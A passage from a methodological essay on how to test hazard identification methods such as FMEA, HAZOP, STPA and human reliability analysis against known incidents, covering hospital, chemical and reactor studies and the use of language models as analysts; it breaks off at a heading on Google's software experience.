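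The evaluators knew what had happened, so hindsight may have inflated the overall figure. The differences between types of factor are better evidence, because the same evaluators judged the same incidents. An evaluator who is too generous about equipment will probably be too generous about management as well. Part of the gap may still come from the matching rule. The evaluators expected the methods to cover management and information mainly in general terms, without naming the specific failure. For example, an analysis might mention that training could be inadequate but not that the night shift had never heard about a new valve. A judge who accepted such general statements would give a figure above 0.33.

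The hardest contributors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process. The operators of the coolant injection system misdiagnosed its state when they pressed the start button without knowing that the turbine was already turning. Suokas and Pyy called for new methods to deal with such misdiagnosis. STPA's search for missing feedback addresses this problem directly, but the study was done too early to include STPA.

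### Hospital teams and their own incident records

Hospital researchers have gone a step further by comparing incidents with analyses that a team really carried out. Most of them used FMEA.

In 2009, staff at two teaching hospitals in one English National Health Service trust carried out separate FMEAs of the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Shebl and colleagues then searched the trust's database for incidents from the previous three years. They found 52 but excluded 30, for example because the patient was a child or on dialysis. The FMEA teams had listed the type of failure behind 13 of the remaining 22 or 59%. Seven of the nine incidents they missed were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. In the other two, someone had prescribed the wrong route for the drug.

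The FMEA worksheet is probably not why the teams failed to list omitted doses, since the most obvious way for the step "give the dose" to fail is that nobody gives it. The teams also worked in the hospitals where these incidents had happened, and some members had probably heard of a missed dose. That knowledge makes a team's hits less impressive and its misses more worrying.

The 59% also appears to count an incident as foreseen if either team had listed its type of failure. The same researchers had earlier compared two FMEA groups, and Potts and colleagues say that only a small number of risks were on both groups' lists. A hospital with one team would therefore probably have foreseen fewer than 13 of the incidents.

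Yang, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data*, studied the planning of stereotactic body radiotherapy, which aims high doses of radiation at a small target. A group of doctors, physicists and other staff identified 63 failure modes. The group had anticipated 20 of the 33 near misses in the department's records, a hit rate of 61%.

The paper's abstract gives a much more favorable figure, saying the FMEA failed to identify 17% of failure modes, or 13 of the 76 in the FMEA and the incident records combined. But a team can improve this figure just by listing failures that never happen. If the group had added 100 far-fetched failure modes, the figure would have fallen to 13 out of 176, or 7%, even though the group would still have failed to identify the same 13 near misses.

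At a cancer centre in England, a team of seven spent about 30 hours on an FMEA of lung radiotherapy and agreed on 36 failure modes. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, compared these with 38 incidents that staff had reported over two years. The team had anticipated 25 of the incidents, a hit rate of 66%. Of the 13 it missed, six were delays and three were problems with appointment times. In two others, staff had not taken a required weekly image, and in another, nobody had told the patient that the purpose of the treatment had changed. The last was a software fault that produced an unusable treatment plan, and the manufacturer considered the fault rare and unpredictable.

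The hit rate depends heavily on whether delays count. If the nine delays and appointment problems are excluded, the team foresaw 25 of the remaining 29 incidents, or 86%. A long enough delay can harm a cancer patient, though an FMEA about radiation errors arguably need not include late appointments.

The matching may also have been generous. Gilmore drafted the first 34 failure modes, partly from old risk assessments, then led the exercise and carried out the analysis. Some failure modes were broad. "Planner produces undeliverable plan" covered several different errors and matched three incidents. At the step where doctors decide on treatment, the only failure modes listed were choosing radiotherapy for an unsuitable patient and prescribing a poor dose. Yet five of the seven incidents at this step were failures to complete an electronic form correctly. Some of these five may be among the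 missed delays, but none of the other misses was a form error, so the rest of the five must have been matched to some broader failure mode.

### A test on incidents that had not happened yet

The staff in these hospital studies may have known about many of the incidents. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (2024), Kornek, Lotter and colleagues largely avoided this problem by collecting reports at a German university hospital after the FMEA. Staff reported incidents on terminals with buttons for the existing failure modes and another for anything new. When a report matched nothing on the list, a safety officer worked back from the incident to the failures that could have contributed to it. Staff from several professions reviewed these failures before adding them to the FMEA.

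Over 15 months, staff submitted 304 reports. Of these, 133 were relevant to the FMEA, mainly because the error had led or could have led to unintended radiation exposure. The safety officers linked 91 of the 133 to failure modes already on the list, for a hit rate of 68%.

However, 68 of the 91 reports concerned a single failure mode, in which staff had left out, mislabelled or wrongly outlined an organ that the radiation was supposed to spare. Without those reports, the hit rate is 23 out of 65, or 35%. The team had also foreseen 17 of the 31 near misses, but 14 of these involved the same failure mode. Excluding those 14 leaves three foreseen out of 17. The adjusted figures are approximate because some reports fitted more than one failure mode.

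Another way to score the test is to count failure modes instead of reports. The reports involved 11 of the 23 failure modes on the original list and led the hospital to add 16 more, so the team had thought of 11 out of 27, or 41%. This is a better measure of how well the team thought of different things that could go wrong, while the 68% from counting reports is a better measure of how much of a hospital's day-to-day problems the list covers.

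The terminals may have raised the hit rate, since pressing a button is easier than describing a new problem. But failures that the hospital prevented because of its FMEA can't count as hits. The hospital could partly correct for this by also counting the times a new safeguard caught a failure.

Kornek and colleagues compare their near-miss result with that of Yang and colleagues, but mistakenly say that the earlier FMEA identified 13 of the 33 near misses. It identified 20 and missed 13, so its hit rate was 61%, not 39%.

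*Implementation of an FMEA-guided quality-improvement workflow is associated with improved setup accuracy* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares 63 lung radiotherapy patients treated under a hospital's old procedures with 65 treated after an FMEA. The comparison is useful for learning whether patients benefit from the changes that follow an FMEA, but it can't show which hazards the team overlooked. The new procedures also included breathing coaching and double checks, which could have helped even if the FMEA had missed many hazards.

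### Whether the misses mattered

A team that misses 40% of incidents may still be doing a good job if it misses only trivial ones. Yang and colleagues found some support for this. The events their group missed were significantly less severe than the failures it had foreseen, and all ranked in the lower half by risk priority number. This number is the product of three scores, each from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Similarly, the four failure modes that Gilmore and Rowbottom added after reviewing the incidents scored between 2 and 64, while the highest score on their original list was 400.

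*Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), an earlier conference abstract of the first study, gives reasons to doubt this reassurance. It reports that the incident system had recorded three of the 13 missed events as severe or critical, and it places the missed events in the middle half of the ranking, not the lower half.

Knowing how an incident ended may also lower the severity score people give it. In the antibiotics study, reporters rated all their incidents as causing no harm or minor harm, but the FMEA teams had given most of the same failures a severity between 5 and 7 out of 10. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the reporters had seen what happened to the patient, while the teams were imagining what could happen and perhaps assuming the worst. If so, failures that a hospital discovers through a harmless incident will tend to look less serious than those its FMEA team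 imagined.

Kornek and colleagues dealt with this by rating every new failure mode according to its worst plausible outcome, whatever had happened in the incident. They found no significant difference in risk priority between the new failure modes and the old ones. They suggest that leaving out reports with negligible effects could also explain why their results disagree with the earlier studies.

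At least one of their new failure modes was plainly serious. If an administrator mistypes a returning patient's date of birth, the computer may not find the patient's file, so the administrator creates a second one. Doctors who see only the new file may not learn that the patient has already had radiotherapy, and could prescribe too much. Staff reported this seven times, all near misses.

The risk priority number is also a poor way to decide what matters. Shebl and colleagues point out that the three scores are only rankings, so a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a severity of 4, and multiplying the scores makes little mathematical sense. In the lung radiotherapy FMEA, calling the wrong patient for treatment scored 10 for severity but 2 for both likelihood and detection. The product was 40, which ranked it 31st out of 36. Positioning a patient less than 5 mm out of place scored 252 and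 ranked fourth. A team that missed a catastrophic failure could therefore still report that it had missed only low-priority ones.

### Things that nobody does, and problems outside the diagram

Many of the failures that hospital teams missed were omissions, such as a dose not given, an image not taken or a patient not told. Gilmore and Rowbottom say their team had talked mostly about people doing things wrongly, and less about delays or omissions. They think the scoring contributed, because a delay or a failure to communicate may cause distress but no physical harm that the team can easily score. They suggest asking what ensures that each step in the process happens.

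Staff can also know about a problem and still leave it out. The warfarin clinic in the study by Potts and colleagues had already carried out root cause analyses of critical incidents, interviewed its staff and discussed risks at a governance board. The root cause analyses had identified communication with other health services, especially family doctors, as a major problem, but both the SWIFT group and the FMEA group largely left it off their lists. Both groups also largely omitted the choice and checking of the machines that measure how quickly blood clots, which the board had often discussed. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, even though the clinic takes blood samples.

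Much of this came from the task diagram that both groups used. It covered only work under the clinic's control, so a letter that went astray between the clinic and a family doctor had no obvious place in it. Someone in the FMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but the group set the subject aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise, and it never reached the final list.

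Potts and colleagues compared the lists with the earlier findings in words and did not calculate a hit rate. A hit rate would have reflected the diagram as much as the methods. Time also mattered, since the SWIFT workshop lasted two hours and the FMEA workshop six, and nine of the ten participants wanted longer. The two groups also disagreed about which hazards were serious. None of the FMEA group's 12 top-rated hazards had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all.

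Potts and colleagues estimated the total number of risks from the overlap between the two lists. Counting partial matches as half, they arrived at 190, which would leave about 80 on neither list. That estimate may be too low because both groups worked from the same diagram.

### Hazard analyses and later chemical accidents

Chemical plants should be the best place to test HAZOP, because many have used it for decades and the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, publishes detailed investigations of accidents. But researchers who review these cases have mostly asked what was wrong with a site's safety management, rather than whether its hazard analysis had identified the accident beforehand.

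Baybutt (2016), in *Process Safety Incidents*, reviewed 68 completed CSB investigations and found that the hazard analysis was deficient in every case where the site had done one. The deficiencies include failing to identify the incident, but also listing safeguards that were too general or relied on people following procedures. Analysts who listed inadequate safeguards may well have thought of the accident and been wrong about what would prevent it, so the finding does not imply a hit rate of zero.

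Suppose reviewers obtain the HAZOP records of 20 plants that later had accidents. Eight do not mention the accident, seven mention it but rely on an alarm that did not work, and five recommend a change that the owners never made. The reviewers could fairly say that the HAZOP was deficient in 15 of the 20 cases. But the teams had identified the accident in 12 of them, a hit rate of 60%.

Other accounts of failed hazard analyses combine these problems in the same way. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009), written at the CSB, uses past investigations to show how hazards can remain "undetected or unappreciated". A 2025 list of ten common misses from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers includes poor hazard identification but also poor record-keeping and failure to act on recommendations. Such accounts can help a company improve its analyses, but only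 the hazards that analysts failed to detect would count as misses in a known-failure test.

Many of the 68 cases may have had no hazard analysis to score. According to Primatech, the company where Baybutt worked, only about 40% of the incidents involved processes covered by the US process safety rule, which requires such an analysis. The sample is also biased, because a review of accidents leaves out every plant where a HAZOP prevented one.

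A more recent review, *From Reports to Insights* (Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues, 2026), classified 81 incidents from March 2020 to January 2025 and never found hazard analysis to be the primary factor. The most common primary factors were the condition of equipment (22 incidents) and human and organisational factors (19). This doesn't really contradict Baybutt's review, because *From Reports to Insights* defined the primary factor as the one that led directly to the incident, and an omission from a HAZOP worksheet could hardly ever meet that definition. The classification also relied on short CSB summaries of incidents that the agency had chosen not to investigate fully, and these are unlikely to include much about what a HAZOP team wrote years earlier.

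Both reviews suggest where to look for hazards that analyses miss. Baybutt found problems with non-routine operations in 62% of cases and recommends that hazard analyses address these operations directly. In the newer collection, 34 of the 81 incidents involved maintenance. The evaluators in Finland had also expected maintenance errors to be among the hardest contributors to identify. This doesn't prove that HAZOP teams neglect maintenance, since maintenance could cause many accidents even after a good analysis. The CSB (2018) has recommended that US rules require hazard analyses to include reviews of damage mechanisms, such as corrosion. These reviews would address some of the equipment failures.

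Researchers can avoid selecting plants by their accidents if they choose an analysis first and then follow the plant. *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (Taylor, 1981) studied how complete a risk analysis was during the construction and operation of a Danish chemical plant. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) repeated an analysis at several stages of the unit's design and construction. *Importance of the quality management of safety analysis* (Rouhiainen, 1993) judged four existing safety analyses against operating experience.

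This design is fairer, but a few plants will have few serious accidents to check against. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, searched for direct evidence on whether quantitative risk analyses do what their users claim, and found very little. Following plants would work better with small leaks and near misses, which happen often enough to give useful counts.

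### Incidents that nobody reports

Small incidents pose a different problem because people report only some of them. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a hospital's reporting system recorded about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records. In another study, voluntary reports covered only 1% of prescribing errors. Nurses estimate that they and their colleagues report between 25% and 63% of medication errors.

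Some kinds of incident are much easier to notice or admit than others, so staff report them at different rates, which can bias the hit rate. If staff reported every kind at the same low rate, the hit rate would be less precise but still roughly right. Suppose a ward has 500 prescribing errors and 100 omitted doses in a year, and its FMEA covers all the prescribing errors but none of the omitted doses. The true hit rate is 500 out of 600, or 83%. If staff report 1% of the prescribing errors and 25% of the omitted doses, the database will contain five prescribing errors and 25 omitted doses. A researcher would then calculate a hit rate of 5 out of 30, or 17%.

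The bias can also make a team's analysis look more complete than it is. Physicists and radiographers reported all 38 incidents in the lung radiotherapy study, and doctors reported none. A doctor who outlines a tumour slightly wrongly may not notice, and the staff who check the plan may catch only large errors. The FMEA team had decided to consider only the most severe outlining errors. When Gilmore and Rowbottom later rescored this failure mode for a subtler error, its risk priority number rose from 120 to 240. Such an error could be missing from both the FMEA and the incident reports, so it would not count as a miss. More generally, staff who don't think of something as a failure probably won't list it or report it.

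A low count is therefore hard to interpret. In the German hospital, nobody reported 12 of the 23 original failure modes during the 15 months. Kornek and colleagues think eight were probably just rare. For the other four, they could not tell whether the safeguards were working or staff were not reporting. They suspected under-reporting overall, because they received 0.6 reports per 1,000 treatment sessions, while another group had recorded 1.3 errors per 1,000 attendances. *Radiation incident learning in multi‐site centers* also warns that the number of reported incidents does not always reflect outcomes, and that this can be a particular problem when a health system compares its sites.

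Testers can reduce the bias by having reviewers search a random sample of patients' records for incidents, as in the comparison that produced the 6% figure. This takes much longer than searching a database, but it doesn't depend on whether someone chose to report an incident. It would still miss errors that left no trace in the records.

Reporting is probably much more complete for serious chemical accidents. Since 2020, US sites have had to report any accidental release that causes a death, a serious injury or more than $1 million in property damage. The 81 incidents in the newer review caused 14 deaths and 65 serious injuries. None of the 38 lung radiotherapy incidents harmed a patient, so the hospital hit rates mostly measure how well teams foresee everyday errors and may not apply to disasters.

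### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

| Study | Events | Method | Run or judged afterwards? | Blind? | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suokas and Pyy | 69 process industry incidents | HAZOP, action error analysis, FMEA, MORT | Judged afterwards | No | 55% of contributors |
| Shebl and colleagues | 22 drug incidents | FMEA by two teams | Run | No, the teams worked in the same hospitals | 59% of incidents |
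| Yang and colleagues | 33 radiotherapy near misses | FMEA | Run | No, the near misses were in the department's own records | 61% of near misses |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 38 radiotherapy incidents | FMEA | Run | No, the team worked at the same centre | 66% of incidents |
| Kornek and colleagues | 133 radiotherapy reports | FMEA | Run | Partly, because the reports came after the FMEA | 68% of reports, or 41% of failure modes |
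| Potts and colleagues | Earlier findings about one clinic | SWIFT and healthcare FMEA | Run | No, the groups worked for the same service | None calculated, but little overlap |
| Baybutt | 68 chemical accidents | Whatever each site had used | Run by the sites | Yes, the accidents came later | None calculated |

This table doesn't show whether FMEA does better than HAZOP, or whether radiotherapy teams do better than the teams that studied antibiotics. Suokas and Pyy's 55% is a share of contributors, and one incident can have several. The hospital percentages are shares of incidents, and an incident counts as found if the team listed one matching type of failure. If Suokas and Pyy had counted an incident as found whenever the methods would have identified at least one contributor, their figure would almost certainly have been higher.

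The differences between the hospital studies are also small enough to be due to chance, with 95% intervals of roughly 39% to 77% for the antibiotics study and 50% to 79% for lung radiotherapy. In the three radiotherapy studies, the hit rate rises as the list of failure modes gets shorter, from 61% with 63 failure modes to 66% with 36 and 68% with 23. If this pattern is not due to chance, it is probably because shorter lists have broader entries, which match more incidents. The studies also made different decisions about which incidents were relevant, and such a decision can change a hit rate by 20 percentage points, as it did for the delays in lung radiotherapy.

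None of these studies tested STPA, so they provide no figure to compare with the single hit in EPRI's test. Only Suokas and Pyy scored several methods against the same set of incidents, and they relied on evaluators' opinions of what those methods would have found.

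## Separating the method from the analysts who apply it

Suppose a HAZOP team and an FMEA team analyse the same systems, and only the HAZOP team finds the cause of an accident. HAZOP may have led the team to it. But the HAZOP team may also have had better engineers, an engineer who had worked at a plant with a similar accident, or three weeks for the analysis when the FMEA team had three days. A company choosing a method needs to know which explanation is right. If the extra time explains the result, the company can keep FMEA and allow more time for it.

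### Two methods and six teams

To separate these explanations, the organisers need several teams for each method. They should recruit all the analysts from one pool and assign them to teams and methods at random, so that one method gets more skilled analysts, or more who remember a similar accident, only by chance. Every team gets the same events and the same information packet. The organisers also give a few extra teams the packet but no method, and ask them to list the ways the system could cause harm.

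Every team should also have the same number of hours, although a fixed limit can favour methods that produce findings early. After 20 hours an STPA team may still be drawing the control structure, while an FMEA team has filled half its worksheet. If the organisers let everyone finish, teams using slower methods get more hours. The organisers can instead have teams record when they make each finding, then report hit rates after 20 hours, after 40 hours and at the end.

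In this invented example, nine teams look for the causes of the same 20 events:

| | First team | Second team | Third team | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | 6 | 11 | 13 | 10 |
| STPA | 8 | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| No set method | 5 | 9 | 13 | 9 |

The STPA teams found two more causes on average than the HAZOP teams. But the best STPA team found eight more causes than the worst, and the best HAZOP team found seven more than the worst. If a tester had hired only one team for each method, the HAZOP team would have found more causes in three of the nine possible pairings.

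Chance could easily produce the gap. If the method made no difference, any three of the six scores could have ended up under STPA, which gives 20 possible divisions. The two averages differ by two or more in 12 of them, so the result is very weak evidence for STPA.

Three teams per method are too few for a significant result, however large the gap. Even if the STPA teams had taken the top three places, two of the 20 ways to divide the six teams into groups of three would be that extreme (one in favour of each method), which is a probability of 10%. With four teams per method there are 70 divisions, and the probability of the most extreme result falls to about 3%. Adding events doesn't solve this, because even two hundred events would only make each team's hit rate more precise, and there would still be only six teams.

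The bottom row shows that people can find many causes by thinking hard about the documents. Without that row, a reader might credit HAZOP with ten causes, when it probably added about one. Seegers and colleagues included a similar comparison in their mining truck test. Their baseline was a single agent with the same language model, tools, background files and copy of the code as the full group of agents, but without the group's prescribed steps. A group of agents may also do more work than a single agent, so a tester should compare how much computing each used, as they would compare the hours worked by human teams.

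### Predicting how reactor crews would perform

The nuclear industry has run two large tests along these lines on human reliability analysis (HRA), a related family of methods for estimating how likely operators are to fail at a task and what would make them fail. In both studies, HRA teams predicted how reactor crews would perform in simulated accidents, and the organisers compared the predictions with what the crews did. According to Boring, Forester and colleagues, the first study differed from earlier benchmarks mainly because it compared the methods with data instead of with each other.

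*International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) describes the first study, in which 14 crews of licensed operators came to a research simulator in Halden, Norway, and 13 HRA teams produced 14 analyses. The staff who studied the crews' performance didn't know the predictions. The assessors didn't learn how the crews had done until they had summarised each team's predictions and the team had checked the summary. Having teams check the summaries would be useful in a known-failure test too. If an editor rewrites findings in plain language to hide the method, each team should approve the new wording before anyone compares it with the answer key.

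In one scenario, a tube ruptured inside a steam generator, and the crew had to identify the damaged generator and isolate it. All 14 crews did so in the standard version, but seven did not in a harder version, where the radiation readings that normally point to the leak had failed. According to the project's final report, NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, the estimated probabilities of failure varied a great deal from method to method. Some teams of analysts gave low probabilities for the tasks that crews found hardest. In several analyses, the team correctly identified what would make a task difficult but didn't raise the probability to match. No method gave estimates that were consistently too high or too low.

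Only one of the methods had more than one team, so the organisers could not tell how much of this variation came from the analysts. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports on a second study that addressed this problem by having at least two teams use each method. Nine teams used four methods to predict how four crews would perform on a US plant's training simulator. This time, the teams could visit the plant and interview its trainers.

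In the hardest scenario, a failed electrical panel set off many alarms, and soon afterwards the reactor's main coolant pumps lost the water that protects their seals. The crews had seven to nine minutes to stop those pumps and start a backup pump before the seals overheated. All four crews stopped the main pumps, but one crew did so too late, and none started the backup. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports that many of the HRA teams had underestimated the difficulty of this task.

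Teams that used the same method usually gave probabilities within a factor of about ten of each other, while the estimates from all nine teams spanned a factor of about 10 to 30 for most tasks. Much of the disagreement would therefore probably have remained even if every team had used the same method. For the easiest task, the highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of about 1,000. All three crews that attempted it succeeded, but that is compatible with any failure probability from about 0.06% to 44%, so their results can't be used to tell which team was right. Forester and colleagues concluded that the study was too small to identify any method as clearly superior.

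The most useful result for a tester comes from the two teams that used ASEP, a simple method that relies mainly on a curve relating the time available to the chance that operators fail to diagnose the problem. The second team kept close to the method's instructions and checked whether the plant's procedures covered the actions required. The first team went beyond the instructions and worked out how complications would mislead the operators and delay them in reaching the right step of a procedure. Where the two teams' accounts differed, the first team's usually agreed better with what the crews did. If only the first team had taken part, ASEP would have received credit for work that its instructions don't require.

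One team using another method misunderstood the definition of a task and gave it a very low probability of failure. If only one team had applied each method, this error would have looked like a flaw in the method. The plant visits also caused differences between teams. After talking to trainers about the hardest task, one ASEP team believed the crews' experience would help them, while the other concluded the crews' training was inadequate. In the first study, all the teams had relied on the same written package and could ask questions only in writing. This kept their information the same, but some felt it prevented a proper analysis.

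These studies are a good model for designing a known-failure test, but they aren't evidence about hazard identification, because the organisers told the HRA teams which failures to consider, such as a crew failing to isolate the damaged generator in time. Bye and colleagues say testing whether analysts can identify such failures for themselves would require a different design.

### Experiments on hazard analysis

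In their student experiment, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner used a cheaper way to allow for differences in skill. They rotated the methods between the groups:

| System | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train door controller | STPA | FMEA | FTA |
| Anti-lock brakes | FMEA | FTA | STPA |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | FTA | STPA | FMEA |

An unusually able group raises the average of every method in this design, but only one group applied each method to each system. If group C knew a lot about brakes, that knowledge would make STPA look better. A few of the students had already learned FTA or FMEA, and none reported knowing STPA, so prior training can't explain why STPA came out ahead.

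The STPA groups may have reported more requirements than the FMEA groups partly because they spent longer on the task. Of every 100 requirements reported, about 44 came from STPA, in an average of 116 minutes, and 33 from FMEA, in 94. At the same rate, the FMEA groups would have reported about 40 in 116 minutes. But they had two hours and stopped an average of 26 minutes early, which suggests that they were running out of ideas. STPA's lead in the variety of requirements is also a little smaller than the paper's text implies, because the text reports the medians for FMEA (0.60) and FTA (0.30) as means. The actual means were 0.63 and 0.40.

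In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues used signal detection measures to score participants' findings against a reference set of risks. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, by contrast, had only the students' own lists to compare. Hulme and colleagues compared STPA with EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. In EAST-BL, analysts ask what would happen if a link between people, tasks or information broke. In Net-HARMS, they look for risks that arise when problems in different tasks interact. Participants using STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had weak to moderate validity, with no statistically significant differences between them. Neither experiment shows how many causes of real accidents the participants would have found.

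The participants applied their method twice, and the agreement between their first and second attempts was also only weak to moderate. Some of the spread between teams in any test must therefore come from the same people giving different answers on different days. Organisers can measure this by asking a few teams to repeat an analysis some weeks later.

The number of analysts also matters. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, report that individuals did poorly with Net-HARMS, but that validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled each group's analyses. We would expect roughly this result, because if five analysts each find 30% of the causes independently, their combined list will contain 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, of them. A test that compares the pooled findings of ten STPA analysts with those of a four-person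 HAZOP team therefore partly measures the effect of having more analysts.

### When analysts don't follow the method

A team may say it is using STPA and do something else. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026), a talk at an MIT workshop, describes an audit of a government project that had applied STPA to an important information system for several years without producing the expected results. Thomas and Young compared the work with SAE J3307, an industry standard for STPA, on 70 items. The team had fully addressed none of them, mostly addressed one, partly addressed ten and not addressed 57. The other two did not apply. The standard came out only in March 2025, so the team may have done much of its work before then.

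Thomas and Young describe the engineers as talented and experienced, but say that they had no formal training in STPA, no experienced facilitator and no plan for the analysis. Without the audit, people might have concluded that STPA doesn't work. Blaming the execution is reasonable here, because a project that left out most of STPA is weak evidence about the value of the full procedure. But if supporters blame poor execution for every bad result, no result can count against the method. Supporters are also less likely to audit a success. The two MIT analysts in EPRI's test had not worked through all the control actions either, and people still cite their result in favour of STPA.

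The fair approach is to check every team's work against its method's instructions before anyone compares the findings with the answer key. The organisers can then publish one hit rate for all the teams and another for those that followed the instructions. The rate for all teams is usually more relevant to a company, since its own engineers will make the same mistakes. Medical researchers similarly count every patient assigned to a drug, including those who stopped taking it. The check wouldn't always favour the better analysts. In the US study, it would have marked down the ASEP team whose account was closer to what the crews did.

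STPA needs a facilitator, which adds to the work of using it, though perhaps not by much. Thomas and Young say that before test flights of an aircraft flown by AI, the US Air Force trained a team and completed a facilitated analysis in about one to two weeks. Thomas facilitates such projects, so an estimate from someone else would help.

### Language models as analysts

Language models could make it practical to test a method with many analysts. Six teams of engineers might need months in total, but a tester can give a model the same packet 50 times, 25 with STPA's instructions and 25 without. These runs are more like one analyst repeating the job than 50 different analysts, so the tester also needs several models.

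*Who Analyses the Analyser?* shows how much the choice of model can matter. Its tool takes language models through STPA and makes them consider all four types of hazardous control action for every command, so every model follows the same steps. When the researchers had models analyse the tool itself, a stronger pair produced 18 of the 21 principles on one list and all eight on another, while a weaker pair produced 12 and three. This is good evidence that the analyst still matters when the procedure is fixed, although the test was not blind, because the models' instructions seem to have included these principles. Across five companies' models, the tool listed between 45 and 183 hazardous control actions per system, though some of that range may come from differences between the systems.

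Other studies have mostly assessed the quality of the output. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process* (2026) reports that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were semantically valid, and that the safeguards the models suggested were mostly procedures. These figures measure how many findings made sense, not how many real causes the models found, and the paper predates the newest models. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, compared a structured workflow with an off-the-shelf model alone, which is close to having a group with no method. On one manufacturing example, the workflow produced better hazard findings and saved experts' time, but its results were less complete than those of experts working alone. Wu and colleagues point out that most earlier work of this kind covers single cases or systems, so it is hard to generalise.

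The person operating the model can also contribute to the result. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), slides from another MIT talk, describes people giving ChatGPT the STPA handbook, asking it to analyze a satellite and correcting its answers where necessary. The slides raise the question of whether the person must already be able to identify the right hazards to get them from the model. If so, the test measures that person's skill. A tester should write all the instructions in advance and make no corrections. Seegers and colleagues, for example, developed their prompts on a separate set of incidents.

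A model may also add facts that are not in the packet. *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) lists unsupported assumptions about the plant among the predictable failures of language models in HRA. Some of these assumptions may be true of the plant in the test because the model's training data describe it.

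### Why a model trained on accident reports is not blind

A current model's training data may include the NRC transcript in which Geddes explains why the cooling pump shut itself off. If a tester gives that model a diagram of the injection system and its output includes the limit switch, nobody can tell whether the answer came from STPA, general engineering knowledge or the transcript. Human analysts can also know a case already, but one engineer has read only a small part of what is published about accidents, and can usually say afterwards whether the case was familiar. A negative answer from a model is weaker evidence, because a report can influence the model's output even if the model can't identify the report.

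General knowledge of accidents is usually fair to use, since a company would want an analyst, human or not, to know that valves leak and that operators mute alarms. This knowledge is unfair only if the test is supposed to show what engineers could have foreseen in 1995, because a model trained in 2026 can draw on three decades of later lessons.

Several published tests are open to this objection. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) evaluates a model's generated accidents by how closely they match real ones. If reports of the real accidents were in the training data, a close match may only show that the model remembered them. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* used examples from Leveson and Thomas's handbook, which has been public since 2018, although memory can't explain the correct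 links the model produced that weren't in the handbook. Zhong and colleagues gave the models they tested the factual record of each incident, so the models had to explain a known event rather than foresee one.

Testers have four main ways to deal with the problem:

| Remedy | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use events from after the model's training cutoff | The model can't have learned what happened | There are few such events, and their causes may not be established yet |
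| Use events that nobody has published | Old events with well-established causes are available | Companies must agree to share them, and outsiders can't easily check the result |
| Disguise the system | Public events remain usable | The model may recognise the design anyway |
| Ask the model about the event without the method | It is cheap and can reveal that the model knows the answer | A failure to recall doesn't prove that the model is blind |

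Unpublished events are probably the best choice here, as they are for human analysts. Events from after the model's training cutoff are harder to use because their causes may be published too late. Suppose a model's training data end in January 2026 and an accident happens in March. Investigators may not publish the cause until 2027, when most companies will have moved on to newer models whose training data include the accident. The tester also has to turn off internet access and check that the company hasn't updated the model with later material. Seegers and colleagues gave the agents a copy of the code from just before each fix, with no later history. This keeps the answer out of the material they received, but doesn't change what the model learned in training.

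Disguising a system is difficult. If a tester changes only the names and numbers, a steam turbine with three valves in a row and a limit switch on one of them is still recognisable. Changing the design could remove the cause of the failure. If the hit rate falls after the tester disguises a system, the model may have been relying on memory, or the disguise may have removed information that any analyst would need.

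The recall check is worth doing in every test. The tester first gives the model only the system's name and a short description, and asks what went wrong. Suppose the model names the cause of five out of ten events this way. Given the full packet, it finds eight causes with STPA's instructions and seven with no method. The tester should set aside the five events the model already knew. If the model found those five in both conditions, it found three of the other five with STPA and two without. The hit rate with STPA falls from an apparent 80% to 60%, and the method seems to have added one event.

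A tester can also check whether the model is relying on memory by changing the packet so that it no longer contains the known cause. In the acid tank example, the altered specification would require the controller to take a fresh level reading whenever it leaves manual mode. If the model still predicts that the controller will use an out-of-date level, that prediction isn't based on the documents.

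## Which results carry over to learned software

EPRI's blind test used a pump controller with fixed logic. People who recommend the same methods for AI often point to their long use in nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works. In effect, they argue that because STPA found a design flaw in an industrial controller, it will find the hazards in a system built around a trained model.

Learned software gets most of its behaviour from training on data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. For the argument to work, the trained model's system must share several properties with the pump controller. The design documents must describe what the system does. Analysts must be able to list its commands and feedback, and to trace a bad command to a cause that someone can fix. The system must behave the same way in the same circumstances, and it must not change between the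 analysis and its use.

Ordinary software is a useful intermediate case between physical machinery and learned software, because it has written rules but no physical parts. Google has published more than most companies about using STPA on it.

### Google's experience with ordinary software

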